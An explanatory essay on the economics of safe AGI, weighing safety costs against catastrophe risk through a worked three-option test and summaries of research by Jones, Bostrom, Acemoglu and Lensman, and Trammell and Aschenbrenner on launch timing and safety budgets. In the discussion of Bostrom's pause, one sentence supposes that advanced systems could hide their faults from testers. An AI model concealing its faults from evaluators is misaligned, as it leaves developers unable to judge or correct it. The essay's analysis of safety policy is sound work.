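# When Safe AGI Is Worth Its Cost, and Whether Markets Will Supply the Safety

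## What safe AGI, its cost and its returns mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people can. It could do an enormous amount of useful work, but it could also cause far more harm than any ordinary product. Developers can make that harm less likely by testing, doing research, delaying release, or restricting some of the system's capabilities, all of which cost something. The economics of safe AGI is about whether that cost is worth paying, and whether the companies that decide how much to pay have enough reason to pay it.

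### What counts as AGI

Researchers define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The DeepMind Institute, which Google's AI laboratory launched in September 2026, requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give people. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg uses a scale on which "minimal AGI" handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform,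 and "full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

The expected date of AGI shifts by decades depending on the definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use. Whether AGI is already here also depends on the definition. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Legg thought the announcement was premature.

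The label "AGI" matters much less for the economics of safety. The argument applies to any system whose work is valuable enough that firms badly want to sell it, and whose capabilities are great enough that a failure could harm people far beyond the customer. Such a system may arrive soon. In September 2026, Legg stood by an earlier forecast that gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

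### Safety as a matter of degree

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that never building AGI would avoid all of its risks, but society would then give up everything AGI could do for it. Anyone who wants the benefits has to accept some risk. So *safe AGI* means AGI that its developer has built or restricted to make its chance of causing catastrophe much lower, though not necessarily zero. *Unrestricted AGI* is AGI sold without these safety measures, which makes it more dangerous to people other than its buyer.

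Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) propose in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that risks should be at levels most people would consider tolerable given the severity of the harm, and that the evidence behind the risk estimates should also be acceptable. They treat this standard as either met or not met to keep their analysis simple, but acknowledge that it can be met to different degrees. The degrees matter here because the risk people will tolerate depends partly on what it would cost to reduce it.

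Experts who have estimated the effect of safety measures also expect some risk to remain. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts who rated AI's dangerous capabilities gave on average a 21.5% chance that these would lead to catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures, and a 12% chance with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These opinions are shaky, partly because the survey never specified the measures, so different experts may have pictured different policies. The survey also counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, whereas forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The experts expected cost-effective measures to remove a bit less than half of the risk, and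 this relative drop is more informative than either percentage.

The *cost of safety* is everything a developer or society gives up to make AGI safer. Researchers also call it the safety tax or the alignment tax. The visible costs are money and computing power. Askell and colleagues add delay, which can lose a company the advantage of being first, and lost performance, as when a self-driving car has to drive more slowly. They also count revenue from products a company decides not to build, such as certain kinds of facial recognition.

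### Who gets the gain

Economists judge a cost like this by its effect on *welfare*, which is everyone's gains minus everyone's losses. A new night bus raises welfare by saving its riders time and earning its operator a profit, and lowers it by waking people who live along the route.

The person who takes a precaution seldom receives all of the gain from it. If a homeowner clears a blocked storm drain and keeps water out of seven cellars, including their own, the *social return* is all seven dry cellars and the *private return* is the homeowner's one. With AGI, the social return to safety is everyone's gain from lower risk, before subtracting the cost. The private return is the part of that gain that reaches the developer through sales, reputation, avoided liability and its own survival.

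The two returns differ because of *externalities*, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to the decision or the sale. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A car that cannot stop endangers pedestrians, who had no part in the purchase, as well as the driver who chose to buy it. Benefits can spill over too, since good brakes protect pedestrians who did not pay for them.

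Some spillovers are *public goods*, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and which nobody can keep from those who do not pay. A flood wall, for example, protects every house behind it, including one whose owner refused to contribute. A lower chance of worldwide catastrophe is also a public good. A developer that makes AGI safer cannot limit the extra safety to its subscribers, so it cannot charge most of the people who benefit.

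None of this depends on developers being callous. Askell and colleagues, all three of whom gave OpenAI as their affiliation, analyse companies as if profit were their only motive, but say they find this implausible. Employees and investors also care what their products do to people, and those motives almost always push towards more safety, so the assumption describes a kind of worst case. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help to make them so.

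### Everyday failures and catastrophes

Markets produce safety when buyers can tell which products are dangerous. Buyers avoid those products or pay less for them, which gives companies a reason to take care. With AI, this works best for frequent, visible failures that hurt the buyer, such as a chatbot giving bad advice or insulting people.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms pay for access to it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies, and the chatbot on an agency's website gives unqualified legal advice to a customer who asks about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines it, so it has a reason to train the model further on its own data or to pay the provider for a safer one. In the basic version of the model, the provider loses nothing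 directly when an accident happens, but it still gains from safety because the agencies will pay more for access to a safer model.

Competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each is trying to get ahead of the others. When enough agencies sell similar enough products, they even spend more than would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare. The provider may spend too little, because bargaining over the access fee leaves it with only part of the value its work creates.

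The market might therefore supply more than enough safety against this kind of accident. But Tsoy's measure, market welfare, adds consumers' benefit from the products to firms' profits and does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, though an extension of the model does. A firm can spend too much on safety by that measure and still spend too little once we include that harm. Tsoy also deliberately leaves catastrophes out of the model, and the mechanism gives little reason to expect the same result for them.

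But nearly every step relies on something a catastrophe removes. Buyers learn which products are dangerous by watching them fail, and Askell and colleagues point out that this is a poor strategy when the failure may be irreversible. Most of the victims would not be customers, so they would have no purchases to withhold. People not yet born can't boycott a developer or sue it, and even when victims can sue, courts can make a company pay for damage only up to what the company and its insurers have.

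A catastrophe would also hurt the developer, whose staff and customers live in the same world as everyone else. This gives even a selfish company some reason to take care, but a small one compared with the total loss. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users and the general public 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of vulnerability for nearly all of the 24 risks they considered. They typically rated AI developers 3 or 4, more because of lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity than direct injury. Yet they held developers and governments chiefly responsible for dealing with the risks. Aviation has a similar mismatch, since passengers are more exposed to a plane crash than the manufacturer is. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability law correct much of it. Saeri and colleagues judge that the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

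Some harms fall between the two kinds. AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent do frequent, visible damage, but the victim is usually not the customer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use this as an example of market failure, because the price of developing the product leaves out much of its cost to society. They add that firms have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Frequency alone therefore does not get a problem fixed, and it helps most when the victim is the paying customer or can make the company pay for the damage.

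Safety work also overlaps with work that makes models more useful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) recounts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety technique and turned out to make models more useful. Work that customers pay for may also reduce the risk of catastrophe. How much it does so is an empirical question, and the fact that chatbots have become more polite does not answer it. A developer can have an excellent record on everyday failures and still have spent far too little on preventing rare ones.

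### Three questions, in order

1. Is safe AGI worth its cost to society?
2. Will firms that seek profit supply it?
3. If they will not, what can governments do?

Whether safety is worth its cost has to be settled before asking whether markets will supply it. If safety cost society more than it gained, a company that refused to pay for it would be doing nothing wrong, and a government would have no shortfall to correct. Even when safety is worth its cost, a gap between private and social return doesn't by itself mean that markets will fail to supply it. When safety is cheap, a developer that captures only a small share of the gain may still find it worth buying. The difficult cases are those where safety costs more than the developer's share of the gain but less than the gain to society.

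Most of the tools for answering these questions come from three bodies of research. The first is the economics of product safety. Its benchmark result is that companies invest the socially right amount in safety if markets work well and everyone knows how dangerous a product is. Much of the field studies what happens when those conditions fail and what courts and regulators can do about it, but it developed around goods like cars, whose accidents don't destroy the courts. The second is models of technology races, which grew out of work on firms competing for patents and add the pressure to be first. In one of these models, from *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), developers can end up skipping precautions even though society would be better off if they all took them. The third and newest is work by economists who study growth.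 Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) and Joshua Gans (2025), whose work Tsoy cites, ask how fast society should adopt a technology like AI while it is still finding out how dangerous the technology is.

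## When safe AGI is worth its cost to society

Society can go without AGI, accept unrestricted AGI, or pay for safe AGI. Paying makes sense only if safe AGI, net of its cost, leaves people better off than both no AGI and unrestricted AGI. Someone who compares safe AGI only with unrestricted AGI can defend a safety budget larger than the total benefits of AGI.

### The three-option test

Let B be the benefit of AGI if there is no catastrophe and D the loss if there is one, both relative to having no AGI, which has a value of 0. The chance of catastrophe is p0 without safety measures and p1 with them, and the measures cost c.

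The running example uses B = 100, D = 400, p0 = 10% and p1 = 2%. B and D are in arbitrary units, chosen so that a catastrophe would do four times as much harm as successful AGI would do good.

| Option | Expected value | If p0 = 10% | If p0 = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted AGI | (1 − p0)B − p0·D | 50 | −50 |
| Safe AGI | (1 − p1)B − p1·D − c | 90 − c | 90 − c |
| Highest c worth paying | see below | 40 | 90 |

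Safe AGI beats unrestricted AGI if (1 − p1)B − p1·D − c is at least (1 − p0)B − p0·D, which rearranges to

c ≤ (p0 − p1)(B + D).

The sum B + D appears because a catastrophe causes the loss D and also wipes out the benefit B. Safe AGI beats no AGI if

c ≤ (1 − p1)B − p1·D.

Both conditions have to hold, so the ceiling on c is whichever right-hand side is smaller.

With p0 at 10%, unrestricted AGI is worth 90 − 40 = 50 and safe AGI is worth 98 − 8 − c = 90 − c, so the ceiling on c is 40. If safety costs 30, society ends up with 60 instead of 50. If it costs 45, society ends up with only 45 and would have been better off with unrestricted AGI, even though unrestricted AGI is five times as likely to end in catastrophe.

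If p0 rises to 30%, unrestricted AGI is worth 70 − 120 = −50. No sensible society would choose it, so safe AGI should be compared with no AGI instead. The reduction in risk is worth 0.28 × 500 = 140, but safe AGI is worth only 90 before its cost, so the ceiling on that cost is 90.

That assumes society can go without AGI. If some developer will release unrestricted AGI whatever anyone else decides, going without is not an option, and the ceiling goes back up to 140. Paying 120 for safety would then leave society at −30, which is a loss but better than the −50 from unrestricted AGI.

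### What moves the ceiling

In the running example, removing each percentage point of risk is worth 5, since it removes a 1% chance of losing 500. Safety measures that reduce the risk from 10% to only 6% are therefore worth at most 20. If the measures instead reduce the risk to 2%, the most they are worth rises by 5 for each point added to p0, the risk without them, until p0 reaches B/(B + D), which is 20%. Unrestricted AGI is worth nothing at that point, and the maximum stays at 90 for any higher p0.

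A larger benefit raises the ceiling a little, because there is more to lose. Doubling B to 200 takes it from 40 to 48.

A worse catastrophe justifies spending more on safety only up to a point, after which it becomes a reason not to build AGI at all. Doubling D to 800 raises the ceiling from 40 to 72, and the ceiling peaks at 80 when D is 900. It then falls, because safe AGI still carries a 2% risk and having no AGI is now better than having unsafe AGI. At D = 4,900 the ceiling is zero, and society should refuse safe AGI even if the safety measures are free.

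The test treats safety as a single package that society either buys or refuses, so it does not determine how much to spend when many levels of safety are possible. It also adds gains and subtracts losses as if a benefit twice as large were always twice as good, which is hard to believe when the benefit is enormous wealth and the loss is human extinction.

### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies that trade. He begins with an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs but also carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

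The resulting rule is that society should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk. Here g/δ is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio today is roughly 6. Society should therefore keep the AI running until people are rich enough for the ratio to reach 10.

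How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Jones finds that society should then run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, so society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

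If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never turn the AI on, even at γ = 1. Jones says both risk figures are made up. Nobody can currently tell a 1% annual risk from a 2% one, yet in this model society should run the AI for 40 years at 1% and not at all at 2%.

A second model is closer to the three-option test. Society either adopts AI permanently or does without it, and adopting it carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting for an AI that raises growth to 10%, and for one that delivers infinite consumption on the first day.

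| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption justifies so little risk at γ = 2 because that curvature limits how good consumption can make a year of life. On Jones's numbers, a year at today's consumption has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Infinite consumption therefore closes a gap of one-seventh of the maximum, or 14%. Ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, after discounting for the time it takes, so only 7.1% remains.

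If the catastrophe is extinction, these cutoffs can be applied to the running example, where society should refuse any AGI with a risk above 20%. Lowering the cutoff to 4.9% is equivalent to making D about 19 times B instead of four times. Unrestricted AGI, with a 10% risk, is then not worth having, but safe AGI, with a 2% risk, still is if safety costs less than 59. At γ = 3 the cutoff is 1.9%, so safe AGI narrowly fails even if safety costs nothing. At γ close to 1, unrestricted AGI passes easily. Macroeconomists use values of γ across this whole range, so this technical choice about utility can decide which of the three options is best.

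The right answer also differs between people. A poor person gains far more from extra consumption than a rich person does, and so, on Jones's account, has more reason to take the gamble.

#### Why longer lives change the answer

The cutoffs are much higher if the death rate halves. Jones assumes that it falls from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The cutoffs rise because extra consumption adds little to years that are already nearly as good as they can get, whereas a longer life adds whole new years.

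Nearly all of the 26.5% cutoff at γ = 3 comes from living longer rather than from growth. Jones discounts the future at a combined rate for impatience and death, which is 2% without AI and 1.5% with it. If extra consumption were worth nothing, the future would be worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of present utility without AI and 1/0.015 = 67 with it. A gamble on 67 would still be better than a certain 50 as long as the chance of losing everything was below 25%.

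Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff. For an AI that delivers infinite consumption, with γ = 2, Jones finds that less discounting lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%. The calculation adds up the utility of everyone who will ever live, and longer lives mean more people alive at any one time. The 91.2% result therefore depends on accepting that a larger population can make up for a 91% chance of extinction.

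Jones raises the related worry that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and if they are right, the cutoffs should be lower.

#### Spending time to reduce the risk

Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it, which Houlden (2024) adds in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In one exercise, AI offers 30% growth, and a six-month pause cuts the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause makes society worse off in most of the cases. It helps when utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%.

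Houlden then let the length of the pause vary and reported that in most cases the best choice was not to pause. Those results were wrong, and in August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had found choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds that some pause is optimal for more combinations of values. The post still includes the old table, but its zeros are not evidence against pausing because they came from the faulty code.

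### Delay as a cost of safety

If AGI would cure diseases, people who die while developers are still making it safer will miss the cures. Their lost years belong in c, along with the money and computing power. The fullest attempt to count those years is Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

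The starting point is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. (Nothing in the argument depends on where AGI ends and superintelligence begins.) People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. With x as the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy if

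(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%.

That number depends on several assumptions: success gives everyone the full 1,400 years, a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as next year, medicine makes no great progress against ageing without superintelligence, and only people alive today matter.

Changing one of these assumptions makes a large difference. If superintelligence adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the cutoff drops to 33%. If people can live the full 1,400 years but discount the future at 3% a year, Bostrom's middle value, the cutoff is 44%. These are still very large risks to accept, and the argument does not depend on the 97% figure. But that figure mostly reflects the ratio of 40 to 1,400, so it should not be quoted as a finding about AI.

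#### How long to wait

Most of Bostrom's analysis is about when to launch. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage every year, while people keep dying of other causes. A year's wait buys a better chance of surviving the launch at the price of a worse chance of living to see it. Under his basic assumptions it is time to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

where m0 is the annual death rate before launch, m1 is the death rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk.

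If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a launch threshold of about 19% risk. Reaching it takes a little over nine years from a starting risk of 50%, and eight months from 20%. At the running example's 10%, there is no reason to wait unless research can remove about a fifth of the remaining risk each year.

The best wait before launching AGI is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait with almost no gain in safety. But if the risk is extremely high and research can't reduce it, the best choice is never to launch.

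The death rate in this calculation is too high for short delays. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year because that gives an average of 40 years left to live. But he also reports that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the people now alive. Most deaths come late in life, and a constant rate counts many of them in the next few years instead. With the actual death rate in the formula, the risk below which launching is better than waiting drops from 19% to about 6%. A society facing a 10% risk would then have reason to wait a few years, whereas Bostrom's figures imply launching at once.

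#### Fast first, then a pause

Time spent on safety may also be more useful at some points than others. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then somewhat slower progress for perhaps a year, then diminishing returns.

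On these assumptions, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then hold off deployment for some months or a few years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios it is even worth speeding up the first stage to reach the productive period sooner. The advice depends on the burst of progress being real, and Bostrom gives plausible reasons for it but no measurements. If systems at that level are good at hiding their faults, a short pause could leave developers feeling much safer than they are.

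He also considers safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. With these tests, the best plan is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after repeated failures, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The tests in his model improve the expected outcome even though they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They help only if the people in charge will actually hold back a system that fails.

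A pause could go wrong by coming too early and exhausting the public's patience, or by pushing development into secret military projects. Computing power might also accumulate during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ends. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is a voluntary one in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any such lead would be only a few months.

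If effective treatments for ageing arrived without AGI, people could reasonably wait much longer for AGI. Bostrom treats this possibility as a variation and never estimates how likely it is. It deserves more attention, since narrower AI systems might help produce those treatments.

### Whose lives and wishes count

The obvious objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. Extinction would deprive people alive today of their remaining years and prevent every later generation from existing. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds the omission especially strange because much of Bostrom's earlier work is about the value of those future lives.

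Bostrom says he is considering only existing people and leaves the wider question for later. He has told critics that he does not think this is the correct moral view overall. He sees it as one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and worth working out separately. He also argues that voters and governments already act more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

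It is fair to care less about future people, but even a modest concern for them changes the timing a great deal. In Bostrom's basic model, suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If people alive today consider only themselves, they should wait eight months and launch at a risk of about 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 11 years and launch at about 6%.

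Existing people also want things besides long and pleasant lives for themselves. Many want their children to do well, and many want humanity to continue after they are gone. Bostrom thinks the wish to protect one's family roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but the young have parents and grandparents who can't wait. This is reasonable for family, but the wish that there be people in 500 years gives no matching reason to hurry. Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes but leaves them out of his calculation. Haggstrom suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life.

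The surgery comparison also obscures the question of who may take the gamble, because a surgeon asks the patient first. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and instead proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. His general defence is that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, which is true but doesn't answer Haggstrom's point. A company does not gain permission to launch from a calculation that launching would be good for people on average.

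Bostrom's arguments about how gains and losses are distributed mostly favour speed. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so the best date moves earlier if policy gives extra weight to the worst off. An opposing view holds that everyone deserves about 70 good years and that further years matter much less, which would favour the young and justify a longer wait. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might relieve.

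But Bostrom's central calculation uses averages, which can hide how unevenly the risks and benefits are distributed. He notes that the risk figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and gave the other 4% their 1,400 years would then pass the life-expectancy test, since 0.04 × 1,400 is 56, which is more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch. The treatments might also go only to people who can afford them, in which case everybody would share the risk but a few would get most of the benefit.

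### Waiting in order to learn

Waiting gives researchers time to make AGI safer. It can also be useful even if nobody makes anything safer, because society learns more about the danger before committing itself. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that any sector of the economy can adopt. The technology raises growth, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors that have already adopted it will then be unable to go back. They give the example of schools that come to rely on language models and can't stop when it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

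Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt AGI first in the sectors where damage would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows.

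The best pace of adoption can be very slow. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage would be one to five times the output of an affected sector and that half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

When a technology could do large damage, faster growth in its capabilities is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The damage grows with the capabilities, so faster growth means a worse disaster. Also, when growth is fast compared with the rate at which people discount the future, most of the benefit lies far ahead, and a short delay loses little of it. In sectors where the potential damage is smaller than what the sector would produce with the technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

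These conclusions are nearly the opposite of Bostrom's, mostly because of different assumptions about what happens during the wait. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting reduces output, but nobody dies for lack of the technology. Society also learns equally fast whether or not it uses the technology. If some dangers show up only in use, society learns less from a long wait than the model implies, and a few early trials in low-risk sectors become more attractive. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this, and add that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent the harmful uses. The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, not a timetable for AGI.

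The underlying point also applies well to the three-option test. Going without AGI this year does not rule it out next year, and the chance to decide later with better information is valuable. Suppose that chance is worth 20. If p0 is 30% in the running example, safe AGI must then be worth more than 20 net of its cost, instead of more than 0, so the ceiling on its cost drops from 90 to 70. If p0 is 10%, unrestricted AGI is worth 50 and is still the better alternative, so the ceiling stays at 40.

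### Getting through a dangerous period

Waiting looks worse if the world is already in danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress can make humanity more likely to survive in the long run, even if it temporarily raises existential risk.

In their simplest model, the chance of catastrophe in any year depends on how advanced technology is. For example, a world with nuclear weapons and poor defences against engineered diseases faces some risk every year it stays that way. Moving through that stage twice as fast halves the time spent there, and so halves its total risk. Stopping is the worst choice, because even a small annual risk eventually brings catastrophe if it never goes away. If no later stage is safer, catastrophe will come eventually anyway, so speed cannot make it more likely.

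Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that later stages should be safer because people buy more safety as they get richer. Another holiday matters less to a rich society, and its members have more to lose by dying. The annual risk then rises at first and later falls, a shape that economists call a Kuznets curve. In one simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival from a point where the annual risk is 0.1%. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain that would still be enormous in absolute terms if the future is long.

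The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an early version from 2020. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he objected that it made consumption the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. In the 2024 version the danger does come from technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

The argument is a weaker case for rushing to AGI than it first appears, because it applies to progress in every field at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. Speeding up AI while safety research continues at its old pace looks a lot like that example. Their main results also assume that governments regulate well, and they stress that growth helps largely because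 it brings strict safety rules sooner.

The danger of introducing a technology also differs from the danger of living with it. In Jones's models, each new technology carries a one-time risk when it is introduced, so speed has no effect on the total risk from the technologies that society goes on to develop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that in such cases acceleration can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether introducing several technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them in sequence and on how governments respond. In a 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, provided some risky technology already exists.

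Most of the danger from AGI comes from introducing it, so hurrying towards it does not make it safer. But if AGI could help to prevent wars or pandemics that would otherwise happen, going without it is worth less than 0. If going without is worth −20 and p0 is 30%, society should be willing to pay up to 110 for safe AGI instead of 90. With p0 at 10%, the ceiling is still 40, because safe AGI also has to be worth more than unrestricted AGI, however dangerous the world is without AGI.

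## How much society should spend to lower the risk

Each extra dollar spent on safety probably removes less risk than the one before, so it makes sense for society to keep spending until another dollar would be worth more spent on something else. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that point for the United States. He assumes that somebody will build AI, whereas in his earlier paper he asked whether to use it at all.

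### The value of a statistical life

Jones compares money with lives using the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use a value of about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

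At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 per person that the US economy produces in a year. But people would not have to pay all at once. If the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, Jones estimates that spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified.

That price is for removing the whole risk with certainty, which nobody knows how to do. To turn it into a sensible budget, Jones needs to know how much risk each dollar removes.

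### The spending rule

In Jones's model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. Extinction may happen once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, and its probability δ(x) falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption now, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if there is no extinction, and β discounts V because it comes later. The best choice is the one where giving up another dollar of consumption hurts exactly as much as the lower risk helps:

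u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c·u′(c) turns this into a rule with three factors:

x/c = η × δ × v.

The first factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself. The third, v, is the value of the person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

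Jones puts in a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. This gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

He offers this as a cautious figure, but 0.01 is only a value he finds plausible. It also can't stay fixed, because η depends on how much society is already spending.

### Jones's estimates

For a fuller answer, Jones specifies how the risk falls as spending rises:

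δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·e^(−αx).

The starting risk is δ0, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it, so a risk of (1 − φ)δ0 remains however much society spends. The parameter α sets how quickly the removable risk falls as spending rises.

In the baseline, the starting risk is 1%, the danger is ten years away, a life is worth $10 million, and the curvature of utility is 2. Spending can remove at most half of the risk. An entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% (Jones, August 2025 slides).

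With these inputs, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Change from the baseline | Spending each year (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
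| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of inputs, including starting risks between 0% and 2% and values of a life between $5 million and $15 million. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs.

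In a third of the runs, the recommended spending was zero because the risk was tiny or money did very little to reduce it. The baseline recommendation drops to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead, or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

The figures so far count only people alive today. In the last row of the table, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population. He values each of those lives at twice that of an average American today, because the average American is about 40 and has already lived half of their life. The same change raises the average in the simulations to 18.4%.

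Other economists and philosophers have argued for large budgets without appealing to the interests of future people. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion about AI with a separate model, summarised in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In some of their cases, people would rather not develop the technology at all.

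### A mismatch of units

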